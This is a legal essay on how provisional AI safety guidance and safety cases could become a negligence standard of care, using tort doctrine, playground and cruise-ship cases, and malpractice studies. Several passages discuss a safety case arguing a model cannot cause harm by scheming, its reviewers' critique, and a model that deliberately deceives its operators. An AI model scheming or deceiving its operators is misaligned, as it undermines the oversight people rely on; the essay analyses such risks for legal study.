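# How Interim Regulatory Guidance Becomes a Legal Standard of Care

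## Reasonable care, provisional guidance and AI safety cases

Interim guidance is non-binding official advice that its issuer expects to revise or replace. Regulators publish it when a technology is new and they know too little to write firm rules. They can then see how firms apply the advice, where it fails and what to change in the next version. But regulators do not control who else uses it. If someone is hurt and sues, a court has to decide how careful the defendant should have been. The guidance is an obvious source because it is official advice on that subject, so the court can end up judging the defendant's conduct by a text the regulator published as an experiment.

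Artificial intelligence is now at this early stage. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which offers "initial guidelines" for documenting the safety of training runs. The company said it expected these guidelines to evolve. Two weeks later the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which describes the technical practices the institute thinks developers most urgently need. The institute disclaims any wish to mandate requirements, but hopes to help establish practices that could later inform formal technical standards. Neither text is law, and OpenAI is a private company with no regulatory power, but a party to a negligence suit could still cite either one.

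### The elements of negligence

Negligence is the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists its usual elements as duty, breach, causation and injury (or damage). The plaintiff, the person suing, must show that the claim is more likely than not true.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) poses a hypothetical in which researchers at an AI company, testing what a new model can do, prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines and causes significant property damage.

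Duty concerns whether the company owed the owners of those machines any care at all. It usually did, because the common law puts everyone under a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. The company breached that duty if its containment fell short of the standard of care, which is the level of caution the law requires. Causation has two parts. The damage must be damage that proper care would have prevented, and it must not be too remote or unforeseeable a result of the carelessness. Finally, the damage must be of a kind the law compensates, which includes wrecked machines but often excludes lost profits on their own.

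To set the standard of care, courts usually ask what a reasonably prudent person would have done, and a jury ordinarily decides. As Choi explains, the test is objective, so ignorance of a common technique is no excuse. Matching the rest of an industry is not enough either if the whole industry is lax. But the law does not expect a developer to adopt cutting-edge research that few people yet use.

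Most jurors have some idea of what careful driving looks like because they have driven a car, but few have tried to contain a computer worm. Choi adds that the reasonableness test works badly where practitioners disagree, and points to the long and mostly fruitless effort to define "reasonable" software development. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights notes that the United States has no single authoritative federal standard of care for AI, and expects courts to assemble one from a patchwork of sources. Official guidance would be an attractive source for courts to use.

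The guidance matters much less to the other elements of negligence. A company that ignored advice about documentation is not liable for the worm if the missing document would have changed nothing.

### Texts ranked by legal force

Statutes, which legislatures pass, rank highest. Regulations rank next, and a minister or agency makes them under a power granted by statute, such as the power that section 15 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* gives the Secretary of State. The American equivalent is called a legislative rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), an agency must typically publish a proposed rule, take public comments, and publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. Statutes and regulations both have the force of law. Breaking one can decide a civil suit, because American courts treat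 an unexcused violation of some well-defined safety laws as negligence in itself, a rule called negligence per se.

A statutory code of practice ranks lower. It is a published account of good practice to which a statute gives evidential weight. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE 2024) issues Approved Codes of Practice with the Secretary of State's consent. A code does not forbid anything by itself, and firms may use other methods to comply with the law. But if a firm is prosecuted and did not follow the relevant part of the code, the burden of proof moves to the firm, which must show that it complied in some other way, or "a Court will find you at fault".

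Ordinary guidance ranks below the codes. HSE's standard wording is that following it "is not compulsory", but a firm that does so "will normally be doing enough to comply with the law", and inspectors may refer to it. American agencies can issue guidance without the public comment that a rule requires. The Congressional Research Service points out that they can also withdraw it faster than a rule. This is much of its appeal for provisional advice.

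Voluntary commitments rank lowest because no public authority backs them. Many AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks, company policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies twelve companies with such policies, and all twelve policies provide for their own revision. A legislature can raise such a framework several ranks at once. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

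A text's legal rank is a poor predictor of how much pressure firms feel to follow it. Parrillo (2019), in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, interviewed 135 people across eight fields of American regulation and found that firms often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance that is officially optional. The pressure came mostly from the structure of regulation, and he found little bad faith among officials. A 2017 recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, explained that a firm will not lightly depart from guidance if it needs an agency's approval before it can sell anything, or if it faces ruinous penalties for guessing wrong. The recommendation drew on Parrillo's interviews, so it is not independent evidence. Parrillo also found firms that felt hardly any pressure, which suggests that guidance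 can stay optional in practice where approvals and severe penalties are absent.

An agency tends to describe the force of its texts with its own enforcement in mind, but private plaintiffs bring negligence suits. According to an HSE research summary on strain injuries of the arm and hand, civil courts had probably examined some of the most relevant safety regulations more often, and in more depth, than criminal courts had.

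### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The aerospace, rail and car industries have since adopted it. Unlike a checklist, a safety case reaches a conclusion about an outcome. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the developer must start from the assumption that the system is unsafe and explain why the test results mean it is safe enough, rather than only show that it ran the recommended tests.

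Their paper sketches a small example of a safety case. The claim is that a model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Nobody can measure a probability that small by watching the model for a few weeks, so the developer argues instead that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. The developer lists the relevant dangerous capabilities and sets a red line for each. The evidence consists of test results and reports from outsiders who have tried to draw the dangerous behavior out of the model. The stated scope allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, and once the model has used up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

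Specialists call this an inability argument, and it fails once a model crosses one of the lines. AISI wrote in 2024 that capability tests sufficed for certain severe risks because models of the time lacked the necessary abilities, and that much more capable models might need different arguments and evidence. Buhl and colleagues looked at the likely replacements, such as arguing that safeguards would contain a dangerous model or that the model could be trusted to behave, and found no well-established methods for supporting them. They expected early safety cases to be "somewhat experimental", advised decision-makers not to rely on them until the methods were more robust, and told regulators to expect to update their standards. Yet they also suggested that regulators could use safety cases after the event to judge whether a developer had been negligent. This is hard to reconcile with their advice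 against relying on early safety cases if the accident happens before the methods improve.

Safety cases can have large gaps. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model would need both the stealth of a top human operator and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests on proxy tasks indicated it lacked the necessary capabilities. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining this argument. They reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that DeepMind had not defined severe harm or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

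The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires stealth, citing two incidents that involved none. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The Knight example is weaker because the loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, but the CrowdStrike outage easily exceeded it. Because both were accidents, they are stronger evidence against the premise about stealth than about scheming itself. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which may have answers it did not publish. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the document in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it as a research exercise, which a court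 would also want to know.

If a regulator had copied this argument into interim guidance in 2025, a developer could have followed the guidance fully without ever examining how a disaster could happen by accident. Feakins and colleagues raise a similar but broader concern that established safety engineering builds the case from the first design decisions through to decommissioning, while AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a model that already exists. Guidance based on current AI practice would have the same gap.

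### Hardening and freezing

Guidance hardens when it gains legal or practical force that its issuer did not give it. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same metaphor to describe how codes, principles and private standards can turn into ordinary regulation. Four groups can harden guidance without its issuer's permission.

Courts harden a voluntary standard when they accept departure from it as evidence of carelessness. Insurers can make a risk management program a condition of liability cover, as Marchant says some did for nanotechnology. Auditors and certification bodies need criteria, and a published text saves them from writing their own. Legislatures can write a document into statute or merely express support for it, as California did in a 2018 resolution "expressing support" for the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 principles agreed on by conference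 participants the year before. Marchant takes this as a possible early sign of hardening, which seems generous, since an expression of support puts nobody under a duty.

The groups also influence one another. If insurers require a practice, most firms will adopt it, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence.

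Guidance freezes when an old version keeps its force after the issuer has revised the guidance, or should have. Guidance can harden without freezing. For example, an insurance policy could require an AI developer to follow certain official guidance "as amended from time to time". The guidance would then have contractual force, but the developer's obligations would change with each revision. If the policy named version 1.0 instead, the developer would have to keep following version 1.0 until somebody rewrote the policy.

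A court would freeze the guidance if it held conduct in 2030 to the 2027 text although the regulator had replaced that text in 2029. Judging conduct in 2027 by the guidance of 2027 does not freeze it, even if the trial takes place in 2031, because the defendant could hardly have followed later guidance that did not yet exist.

The Administrative Conference of the United States warned that an agency short of resources may itself leave policy statements in published draft form indefinitely. As one remedy, it suggested giving each draft a date on which the agency would automatically adopt or withdraw it.

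Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system and its setting. Buhl and colleagues also prefer safety cases to detailed rules, partly because rules are slow to change and can lock in poor practice. Regular revision would address the concern about slowness but not the one about setting, since even an up-to-date template may suit one developer's system and not another's.

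### Floors and ceilings

Hardened guidance can act as a floor or a ceiling in a negligence case. It is a floor if departing from it counts against the defendant, and a ceiling if complying with it prevents the plaintiff from arguing that reasonable care required more.

Unless a legislature has provided otherwise, American courts typically treat compliance with regulatory requirements as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, van der Merwe and colleagues write. Choi expects courts to treat compliance with official AI standards similarly, as persuasive evidence of reasonable care but not automatic proof. A legislature can give compliance more weight by enacting a safe harbor, which protects those who follow a named practice from some or all liability. A weaker option is a rebuttable presumption, which requires the court to find that the defendant took reasonable care unless the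 plaintiff proves otherwise. In British health and safety law, following an Approved Code of Practice is enough on the specific matters it covers, while a defendant who departs from it bears a burden of proof.

Mistaken guidance hurts different people depending on whether it acts as a floor or a ceiling. A mistaken floor burdens the developer who has found a better method and must now defend it in court. A mistaken ceiling leaves the injured person to bear the loss from the regulator's early error, and it removes a legal reason for developers to do better than the guidance. Freezing the guidance makes both problems worse. Suppose the regulator has since corrected the imagined guidance built around stealth tests. If the old version survives as a floor, a developer who dropped the stealth tests to work on preventing accidents has to justify that choice. If it survives as a ceiling, a developer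 whose model accidentally brings down a payment network can avoid liability by presenting its stealth test results.

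## How courts weigh compliance with published guidance

In American courts, an unexcused breach of a safety law is usually negligence per se, while compliance is only evidence of care, which a jury may find insufficient. Guidance carries less weight than a statute, whether the defendant followed it or not, but the rules for weighing it grew out of the same cases.

### Breaking a safety statute and obeying one

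Lawyers usually look these rules up in a Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of American common law. Restatements don't bind courts, but many courts adopt their wording. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), someone who violates a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute is designed to prevent the type of accident the violation causes and to protect a class of people that includes the victim.

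Section 15 excuses a violation if the violator is a child or has a disability, took reasonable care in trying to comply, or had no reason to know the facts that made the statute apply. It also excuses a violation if the statute's requirements are presented to the public in a confusing way, or if obeying would have been more dangerous than disobeying. Kritchevsky (2018) points out in *What Does Law Have to Do With It?* that the excuses do not include a judgment that the statute is out of date. In the strong majority of states that follow the doctrine, jurors who think a statute is obsolete must still treat its violation as negligence.

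Under Section 16, a defendant's compliance is relevant to whether the defendant took reasonable care, but it does not settle the question unless the statute makes compliance a defense. Legal writers usually trace this rule to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1892 decision in *Grand Trunk Railway Company v. Ives*.

In May 1884, a Grand Trunk train killed Elijah Smith and his wife as they drove a buggy over a Detroit crossing that had no flagman. Buildings and an orchard hid the railway until a driver was within 15 or 20 feet of the track. The couple had stopped for several minutes, presumably to listen, and a train on a neighboring line had gone by before they drove on. Witnesses for Smith's estate said the train that hit them was going at least 20 miles an hour, where a city ordinance allowed six. The railroad argued that Michigan law left it to a state railroad commissioner to decide which crossings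 needed a flagman, and the commissioner had not ordered one there.

The Court rejected this defense. It reasoned that neither a legislature nor a commissioner can "arbitrarily determine in advance" what ordinary care will require in every later case. An unusually dangerous crossing might need a flagman even if no official had ordered one, and the jury should decide whether it did.

*Ives* supports the modern rule less clearly than its reputation suggests. The railroad relied on the absence of an order, which is weaker evidence of safety than compliance with one. The Court also did not endorse the asymmetry between breach and compliance. On the speed ordinance, it thought the better rule was that a jury may infer negligence from a violation, so it would have let the jury weigh both. Kritchevsky wants the law to return to treating a violation as evidence of negligence, partly because statutes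 can be as outdated or ill-suited to the facts as any private standard.

### When a whole industry is careless

According to Kritchevsky, the Restatement's comments treat government agencies' recommendations, like private bodies' standards, as a form of custom when no legislature has enacted them. Departing from them is therefore not negligence per se, and the jury considers them with the rest of the evidence.

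The leading case on custom is the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. Radio weather reports had predicted strengthening winds, and several other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The crews of the two tugs missed the reports because the tugs' owner, like nearly every other owner, had not supplied radio receivers, and the crews' private sets were not working.

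Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs liable. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and the courts must in the end say what is required. The case did not require so broad a rule. In the part of the opinion that Whitney reprints in *The T.J. Hooper*, a page for economics students, Hand also found that there was "no custom at all" on receivers, since some tugs had them and some did not. He needed to decide only that the minority who thought a receiver necessary were right. Strictly, he held that the tugs were unseaworthy, but courts adopted his reasoning for negligence generally, and Kritchevsky describes it as the dominant rule today.

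Hand stressed that an adequate receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable. Under his approach, a precaution that a few firms already take can become the legal minimum before the industry agrees on it, if it is affordable and works. A developer that ignored interim guidance could not safely defend itself by showing that most competitors had ignored it too.

Treating guidance as custom is a little artificial when the guidance is new. A playground standard that manufacturers have followed for a decade describes what the trade does, while interim guidance on a new technology may describe what a regulator hopes the trade will start doing. The defendant can fairly argue that the practice does not exist yet, but after *The T. J. Hooper* that is only something for the jury to weigh.

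Custom also tends to help plaintiffs more than defendants. Kritchevsky recounts that the legal scholar Clarence Morris argued in the 1940s that falling below an industry's custom proves more than matching it does. Falling below it suggests that a safer method was practical, and that the defendant either failed to learn of it or knew of it and did not bother to use it. Morris distinguished falling below a custom from differing from it, since someone may differ by doing better than the custom. A developer that replaced a recommended test with a better one would be an example, although it would have to convince a jury that the replacement was better.

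### How guidance reaches the jury

In December 1994, nine-year-old Ginger Sierra slipped on a set of metal monkey bars at her school in South Carolina and broke her leg badly enough to need surgery on the growth plates of both legs. Her family's experts said the equipment had originally stood about four feet high over a bench, on which children were meant to lie and pull themselves along. Children began walking across the top instead, which worried the principal. In 1991 the school had the equipment lowered to two feet and the bench removed, but children kept walking across it. It had no handrails, and the narrow bars had no grit on them.

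In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2002), a family suing a school district wanted to show the jury playground guidelines from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, and equipment standards from ASTM, a private standards body. The trial judge excluded both because neither was binding and the district had not adopted them, and the jury found for the district. The South Carolina Supreme Court agreed with the court of appeals that excluding them was an error serious enough to require a new trial. Proof that the district had adopted the guidelines might matter to a claim of negligence per se, but the family did not need that proof to offer the guidelines as evidence of the standard of care.

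The guidelines were to be introduced through Steven Bernheim, an expert witness prepared to testify that they were in effect when Ginger fell and applied to anyone providing playground equipment for public use, including schools. The court held that this was a sufficient foundation. It also relied on the district's purchasing coordinator, who said the district required new equipment to meet the same guidelines. The court would admit the guidelines to illustrate safety practices in the industry, but it denied that they had "the force of law".

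One justice dissented, partly because Bernheim had never explicitly said that the guidelines applied to equipment already in place. That is a fair reading of the testimony, and the majority had to infer the point by combining several witnesses' statements. The dissent also thought the guidelines would have added nothing, since Bernheim had already told the jury that the playground fell short of industry standards. The majority replied that an objective standard would have "greatly enhanced" his opinion. That seems right, because jurors may discount an expert hired by one side but have less reason to discount a federal agency with no stake in the suit. Guidance can therefore influence a jury more than its legal status implies.

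The Municipal Association of South Carolina cites the decision when it advises cities and towns to check their playgrounds for hazards using the published guidelines.

The guidelines in that case were finished, but in *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises, Ltd* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida considered a set that was still a draft. Bonnie Cook broke her hip in 2010 when she tripped on a change in floor level outside a café on a cruise ship. She wanted to rely on five texts that were not binding on the ship, including a land-based standard for walkways, an international circular written for ferries, a fire safety code, and a 2008 draft of federal accessibility guidelines for passenger vessels. The cruise line asked the judge to exclude them all.

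He excluded only the fifth, on marine lighting, because Cook had not blamed the lighting. He accepted that the draft was only a draft and that it concerned disabled passengers, while Cook was not disabled. He still thought it could be evidence of the standard of care and might also show notice, meaning that the cruise line knew or should have known that the floor was dangerous. The company's objections concerned how much weight, "if any", the draft deserved, and the company could raise them by cross-examining Cook's experts and calling its own.

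*Cook* is one trial judge's order, and he had less reason to worry about prejudice because he was going to decide the facts without a jury. But the rule he applied has appellate support from 1975, when a federal appeals court approved the use of Federal Aviation Administration advisory materials in a negligence case. If a draft can be admitted on these terms, it is hard to see how a defendant could exclude interim guidance, which an agency has at least issued, just because the agency expects to revise it.

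Once jurors have the guidance, they may treat it as a good account of reasonable care, give it a little weight, or disregard it. The judge can remind them of its status. In a 1994 case that the Florida judge cited, a trial court admitted federal workplace noise limits and told the jury that they were not binding and could not by themselves establish negligence as a matter of law. Fryc, a legal intern at the Future of Privacy Forum, writes in *Incentives or Obligations?* that courts already use AI risk frameworks this way, but the negligence decisions he cites are the playground case and the cruise ship case.

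### Compliance evidence in strict liability cases

A plaintiff hurt by a product can often sue in strict liability instead of negligence. The plaintiff must then show that the product was defective, and the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. Compliance with guidance therefore matters to liability as evidence of whether the product was defective, rather than whether the manufacturer was careful.

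Michael Sullivan was badly injured when the platform of a six-foot mobile scaffold collapsed and he fell through the frame. He argued that the design was defective because a worker could accidentally rotate the pins that held the platform. The trial judge did not let the manufacturer's expert testify that the design met federal workplace safety regulations and a private industry standard. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether the federal workplace safety agency inspected every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider the agency at all. When they asked to examine a scaffold, defense counsel covered its certification stickers. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

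In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of compliance evidence. According to the lead opinion, such evidence concerns the manufacturer's conduct or a standards body's opinion of the product, whereas the jury must judge the product itself. A manufacturer could presumably still prove the physical features that made the scaffold compliant, but could not add that a regulator would have approved of them.

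The decision does not govern negligence claims. Sullivan had dropped his at trial, and the opinion reasoned that compliance bears on conduct, which would make the same evidence relevant wherever conduct is at issue. The decision is also limited to design claims that ask whether a product's risks outweigh the cost of avoiding them. Only three justices joined the lead opinion, while one concurred separately and two dissented. The manufacturer told the court that at least 45 states admit such evidence. Still, a Pennsylvania plaintiff who expects the defendant to rely on a certificate of compliance now has a reason to drop the negligence claim, as Sullivan did.

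Wittlin (2024), in *Evidence of Compliance*, finds that courts often fail to explain what compliance is supposed to prove in such a case, and distinguishes several possibilities. Compliance may show that the manufacturer behaved reasonably, which is usually not at issue under strict liability. It may be indirect evidence of a particular fact behind the agency's decision, for example that pins of a certain type hold under a certain load. Or it may work like an expert's opinion that the product is safe enough. Wittlin thinks this last theory best explains why most courts admit the evidence, but that it also raises several problems.

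Wittlin would make admission under that theory depend on whether the state wants jurors to judge the design themselves or defer to someone else's judgment, and on whether the party offering the evidence has given them enough information to weigh it. Interim guidance would often fall short on the second point. Jurors would need to know what the regulator had examined and what it had put off until the next version, and a short provisional document may not include this. Wittlin was writing about product defects, but a negligence jury needs the same information if a developer argues that it was careful because it followed the guidance.

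### The argument for a stronger compliance defense

In September 2003 a fire at a nursing home in Nashville killed sixteen people. Thirty-two victims sued, alleging that the home should have had sprinklers. No federal, state or local rule required sprinklers in that type of building, and state inspectors had found the home fully compliant with the fire code a few months earlier. The owner settled. *Providing a Safe Harbor for Those Who Play by the Rules*, by a law professor and four practicing lawyers (Ausness, Barfield and colleagues), uses the case to argue that compliance should count for much more.

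Ausness and colleagues argue mainly that legislatures and agencies know more than a lay jury about how much safety is worth paying for, and that the American constitution gives them the job of making such trade-offs. They also deny that government rules are mere minimums, saying that modern regulations typically reflect the state of the art. They add that juries contradict one another, so a company can face different standards for the same conduct, and that the threat of huge verdicts may drive useful businesses out of the market.

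The owner settled after the Nashville fire, so no jury ever held that the home needed sprinklers. The case does show that litigation is expensive and uncertain even for a firm that has followed the rules. Sixteen deaths in a fully compliant building are arguably also a reason to doubt the fire code.

Defenders of the traditional rule doubt that regulations are as good as Ausness and colleagues think. Schwartz (1997), in *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, notes that courts have long treated regulations as minimum levels of care and concludes that the American Law Institute was wise not to give compliance more weight. Kritchevsky reports that the notes to the third Restatement draw on an argument that regulated industries heavily influence the rules that govern them and that regulation changes too slowly to stay current.

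Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, offers a way to tell when each side is right. Reasonable care requires a precaution when its burden, *B*, is less than the expected harm it would prevent, *PL*, the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose the law of negligence makes a company answerable for two risks. It must then take any precaution for which

*B* < *PL*₁ + *PL*₂

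A regulator that considers only one risk may not require every precaution that reasonable care requires. Suppose a precaution costs an AI developer $5 million and would prevent $3 million of expected harm from a model that deliberately deceives its operators and $4 million from accidents. A regulator considering only deception would not require it, because it costs more than the $3 million of harm it would prevent. Reasonable care would require it, because the total harm prevented is $7 million. A court can therefore accept everything the regulator decided and still find the developer negligent. But if the regulator has properly considered every relevant risk and precaution and chosen what it believes is the best level of safety, Geistfeld thinks courts' deference to that decision can make compliance a complete defense.

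On this test, interim guidance is a poor candidate for a complete defense because its issuer has said the work is unfinished. The argument that juries should respect the experts' decision is also much weaker when the experts have not made a final one. The fairness argument is somewhat stronger, because a firm that followed official advice in good faith has some reason to feel cheated if a jury later calls the advice inadequate.

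Some legislatures have sided with the reformers. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state lawmakers, offers three levels of protection in its *Regulatory Compliance Congruity with Liability Act*. The strongest removes liability altogether. The middle option creates a rebuttable presumption against liability, which the plaintiff can overcome with clear and convincing evidence that the government's standards were "wholly inadequate" or that the company misled or bribed the regulator. The weakest only rules out punitive damages. ALEC counts seven states, including Texas and Michigan, with something like the middle option. The model act covers any "standard, rule, regulation, order, or other action" that an agency takes under statutory authority, so a defendant could at least argue that published guidance qualifies.

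### When federal rules displace state claims

Congress can also take the question away from state courts. Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, including the negligence rules under which most injured people sue. A statute can preempt state law expressly, and Geistfeld gives the example of the federal vaccine statute, which the Supreme Court held in 2011 bars all state claims that a vaccine was defectively designed. Preemption can also be implied, as when the Court held the same year that states could not make manufacturers of generic drugs change their warning labels.

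Guidance normally cannot block state claims, because it creates no federal duty for state law to conflict with. A company can do more than the guidance recommends, or something different, without breaking federal law. Even a binding rule may leave room for state claims. In 2011, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal regulation letting car makers choose between two types of seatbelt did not stop a plaintiff from arguing that one type was defective.

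### Which version counts

Courts start from the text in force at the time of the conduct. Bernheim's testimony laid a sufficient foundation in the playground case partly because he could say that the guidelines were in effect when Ginger fell. But the date of the relevant conduct can be unclear. The school altered the monkey bars in 1991. Bernheim would have dated the federal guidelines to 1981, but could say only that the ASTM standards had applied to schools since at least 1993. The South Carolina Supreme Court admitted both because the family's complaint was partly about the district's failure to bring old equipment up to standard. The district still controlled the playground in 1994, so the texts in force that year were relevant to what it should have done.

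A manufacturer has much less control over a ladder after selling it. ALEC's model act therefore tests whether a product complied with agency standards when it left the control of the manufacturer or seller. An AI developer's control depends on how it releases its model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it at any time, much as a school can fix its playground, so a court might expect it to keep up with each new version of the guidance. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download is closer to the ladder manufacturer.

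If a regulator replaces its guidance and a developer keeps following the old text, the developer can no longer claim to have complied with the guidance in effect, though it can argue that the old method was still reasonable. A plaintiff who tries to hold later conduct to the old text likewise cannot present it as the guidance in effect. The usual foundation, which requires showing that the guidance was in effect at the time of the conduct, therefore gives some protection against old guidance freezing into the standard of care. It gives none where the regulator should have revised its guidance but did not, because the old text is still in effect and the defendant can only argue to the jury that it is outdated.

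A statute stays in force until the legislature changes it, and the Restatement does not list being out of date among the excuses for violating one. Kritchevsky adds that courts apply negligence per se to private standards that a legislative body has ratified. If a legislature wrote version 1.0 of some guidance into a safety statute, a developer that had switched to a better method could be negligent as a matter of law, and no expert could persuade the jury otherwise. If the same text had remained ordinary guidance, it would only have been evidence, and the developer could have explained why it had stopped following it.

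A stricter version published after the accident does not set the standard for the defendant's earlier conduct, but it can still help the plaintiff. If the new version recommends a precaution that was already cheap and available, the plaintiff can argue under *The T. J. Hooper* that reasonable care required that precaution all along. Later practice can also influence a court. The South Carolina court said that the school district should perhaps have applied the guidelines to its old equipment in 1994, and added in a footnote that the district had been using them for inspection and maintenance since 1997.

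Draft guidance further complicates the question of dates. The accessibility guidelines in the cruise ship case were two years old and still unfinished when Cook fell. A regulator that revises its guidance in public will often circulate a draft of version 2 while version 1 is in force. A plaintiff could follow the reasoning of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida and offer that draft as evidence that the developer had notice of a danger version 1 did not mention.

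## Clinical guidelines in malpractice cases

Clinical practice guidelines are published recommendations for treating a condition or carrying out a procedure. Medical societies, government agencies, hospitals and insurers write them, usually as advice. *Of Swords and Shields* (Mello, 2001) cites a 1994 estimate that more than 1,600 had appeared by then. Researchers have counted how often lawyers use guidelines in malpractice suits and for which side, so medicine has better data than most fields on what happens when advice is used in court.

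### Why custom sets the standard for doctors

A doctor who does what other doctors do usually isn't negligent, whereas a tug owner can be negligent even when following industry practice. Mello quotes *Hall v. Hilbun*, a 1985 Mississippi case that requires the care practiced by "minimally competent physicians" in the same field across the country, with allowance for the facilities available. Courts defer to medical practice mainly because judges and jurors have no medical training and are badly placed to overrule the profession on clinical questions.

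Courts rarely depart from this rule. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a woman lost much of her sight to glaucoma after about nine years in the care of ophthalmologists who had not tested her for it. The profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because the disease is rare at that age. But the test was cheap and easy, and the Washington Supreme Court, citing *The T. J. Hooper*, held the doctors negligent. After doctors and insurers lobbied hard, the state legislature passed a statute meant to restore the old rule. Washington's courts have since read that statute narrowly, and Mello says this makes the state atypical.

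If custom is the standard, an expert witness from the defendant's field has to tell the jury what the custom is, and guidelines usually come in through that witness. A guideline is hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as true, so a party needs an exception to the hearsay rule. The usual exception covers "learned treatises", publications that an expert or the judge accepts as a reliable authority. According to *The Role of Practice Guidelines in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Mackey and Liang, 2011), the Supreme Court allowed lawyers to cross-examine experts with medical treatises in 1949, and the Federal Rules of Evidence let experts rely on them directly from 1975. Under the federal rules, a lawyer may read the passage aloud but may not give the jury the document.

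Most courts treat a clinical guideline as one piece of evidence among several. But Mello adds that when a patient offers a guideline as evidence, many courts have presumed that it states the standard of care unless the doctor shows that it did not fit the case.

Mello's main objection is that many guidelines do not describe custom, because they were written to improve on what doctors were doing. Courts have disagreed about this. An Ohio appeals court described the obstetricians' national guidelines as the minimum accepted in the specialty, while a District of Columbia court thought the anesthesiologists' standards were not necessarily mandatory because they were still "emerging".

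David Eddy, a pioneer of the guideline movement, proposed that guideline writers label their recommendations according to how much they know. A "standard" rests on solid evidence about outcomes that nearly all patients want, and departing from one should raise the question of malpractice. A "guideline" rests on partial evidence, and departing from it does not by itself imply malpractice. An "option" leaves the doctor free to choose. Interim guidance on a new technology would seldom qualify as a standard in Eddy's sense. If its issuer labeled each recommendation this way, an expert could at least tell the jury how sure the issuer had been.

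### How often lawyers use guidelines

*Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (Hyams et al., 1995) reviewed 259 claims opened at two malpractice insurers between 1990 and 1992. The sample consisted of every obstetrics and anesthesia claim and a random selection of the others. Guidelines played a part in 17 claims, or 6.6 percent. They were used against the doctor in 12 of these and in the doctor's defense in four, and Mello reports that the remaining one was impossible to classify.

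The researchers also surveyed randomly selected malpractice lawyers, and 578 of the 960 they contacted replied. The lawyers reported that once a suit had begun, guidelines were likely to help the plaintiff in 54 percent of cases and the defense in 22.7 percent. These are presumably percentages of the cases in which a guideline came up, since only 48 percent of the lawyers reported having at least one such case a year.

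Seventeen claims are too few to estimate the ratio of accusation to defense precisely, although the survey showed the same tendency. The 6.6 percent figure may also be too high for malpractice as a whole, because the sample included all obstetrics and anesthesia claims, and those fields had unusually well-developed guidelines. However, claims files are a much better source than published court opinions, which cover less than 1 percent of suits.

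The files also omit suits that nobody brought, including those that a patient's lawyer declined because a guideline plainly cleared the doctor. In the survey, 26 percent of plaintiffs' lawyers said that a guideline had influenced a decision to turn down a case in the previous year, and 31 percent said that one had influenced a decision to bring a case. Those figures are far closer together than 12 and four. Guidelines probably protect doctors more than the litigation record suggests, and much of their effect comes before trial. Twenty-seven percent of all the lawyers surveyed said a guideline had influenced a settlement, compared with 22 percent who thought one had swayed a judge or jury.

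Mackey and Liang see a growing trend toward letting doctors use guidelines in their defense. Their narrative review relies on two examples. In a 1997 Tennessee case, a cardiologist examined a man with chest pain, ordered an X-ray and two heart tracings, and decided he did not need to be hospitalized. The man died at home three hours later. The court ruled for the cardiologist, largely because of guidelines from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, and the appeals court agreed that most experts recognized them as the standard of care. In a 1993 federal case, a woman had a stroke after surgery on a partly blocked artery in her neck. She complained that her doctor had not told her about chelation therapy, an alternative treatment. She lost without a trial, partly because several medical organizations had rejected the therapy for her kind of disease.

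Both decisions show how strong a guideline can be when the profession supports it, but they aren't evidence that the pattern Hyams and colleagues found has reversed, because they date from the same decade and aren't a random sample.

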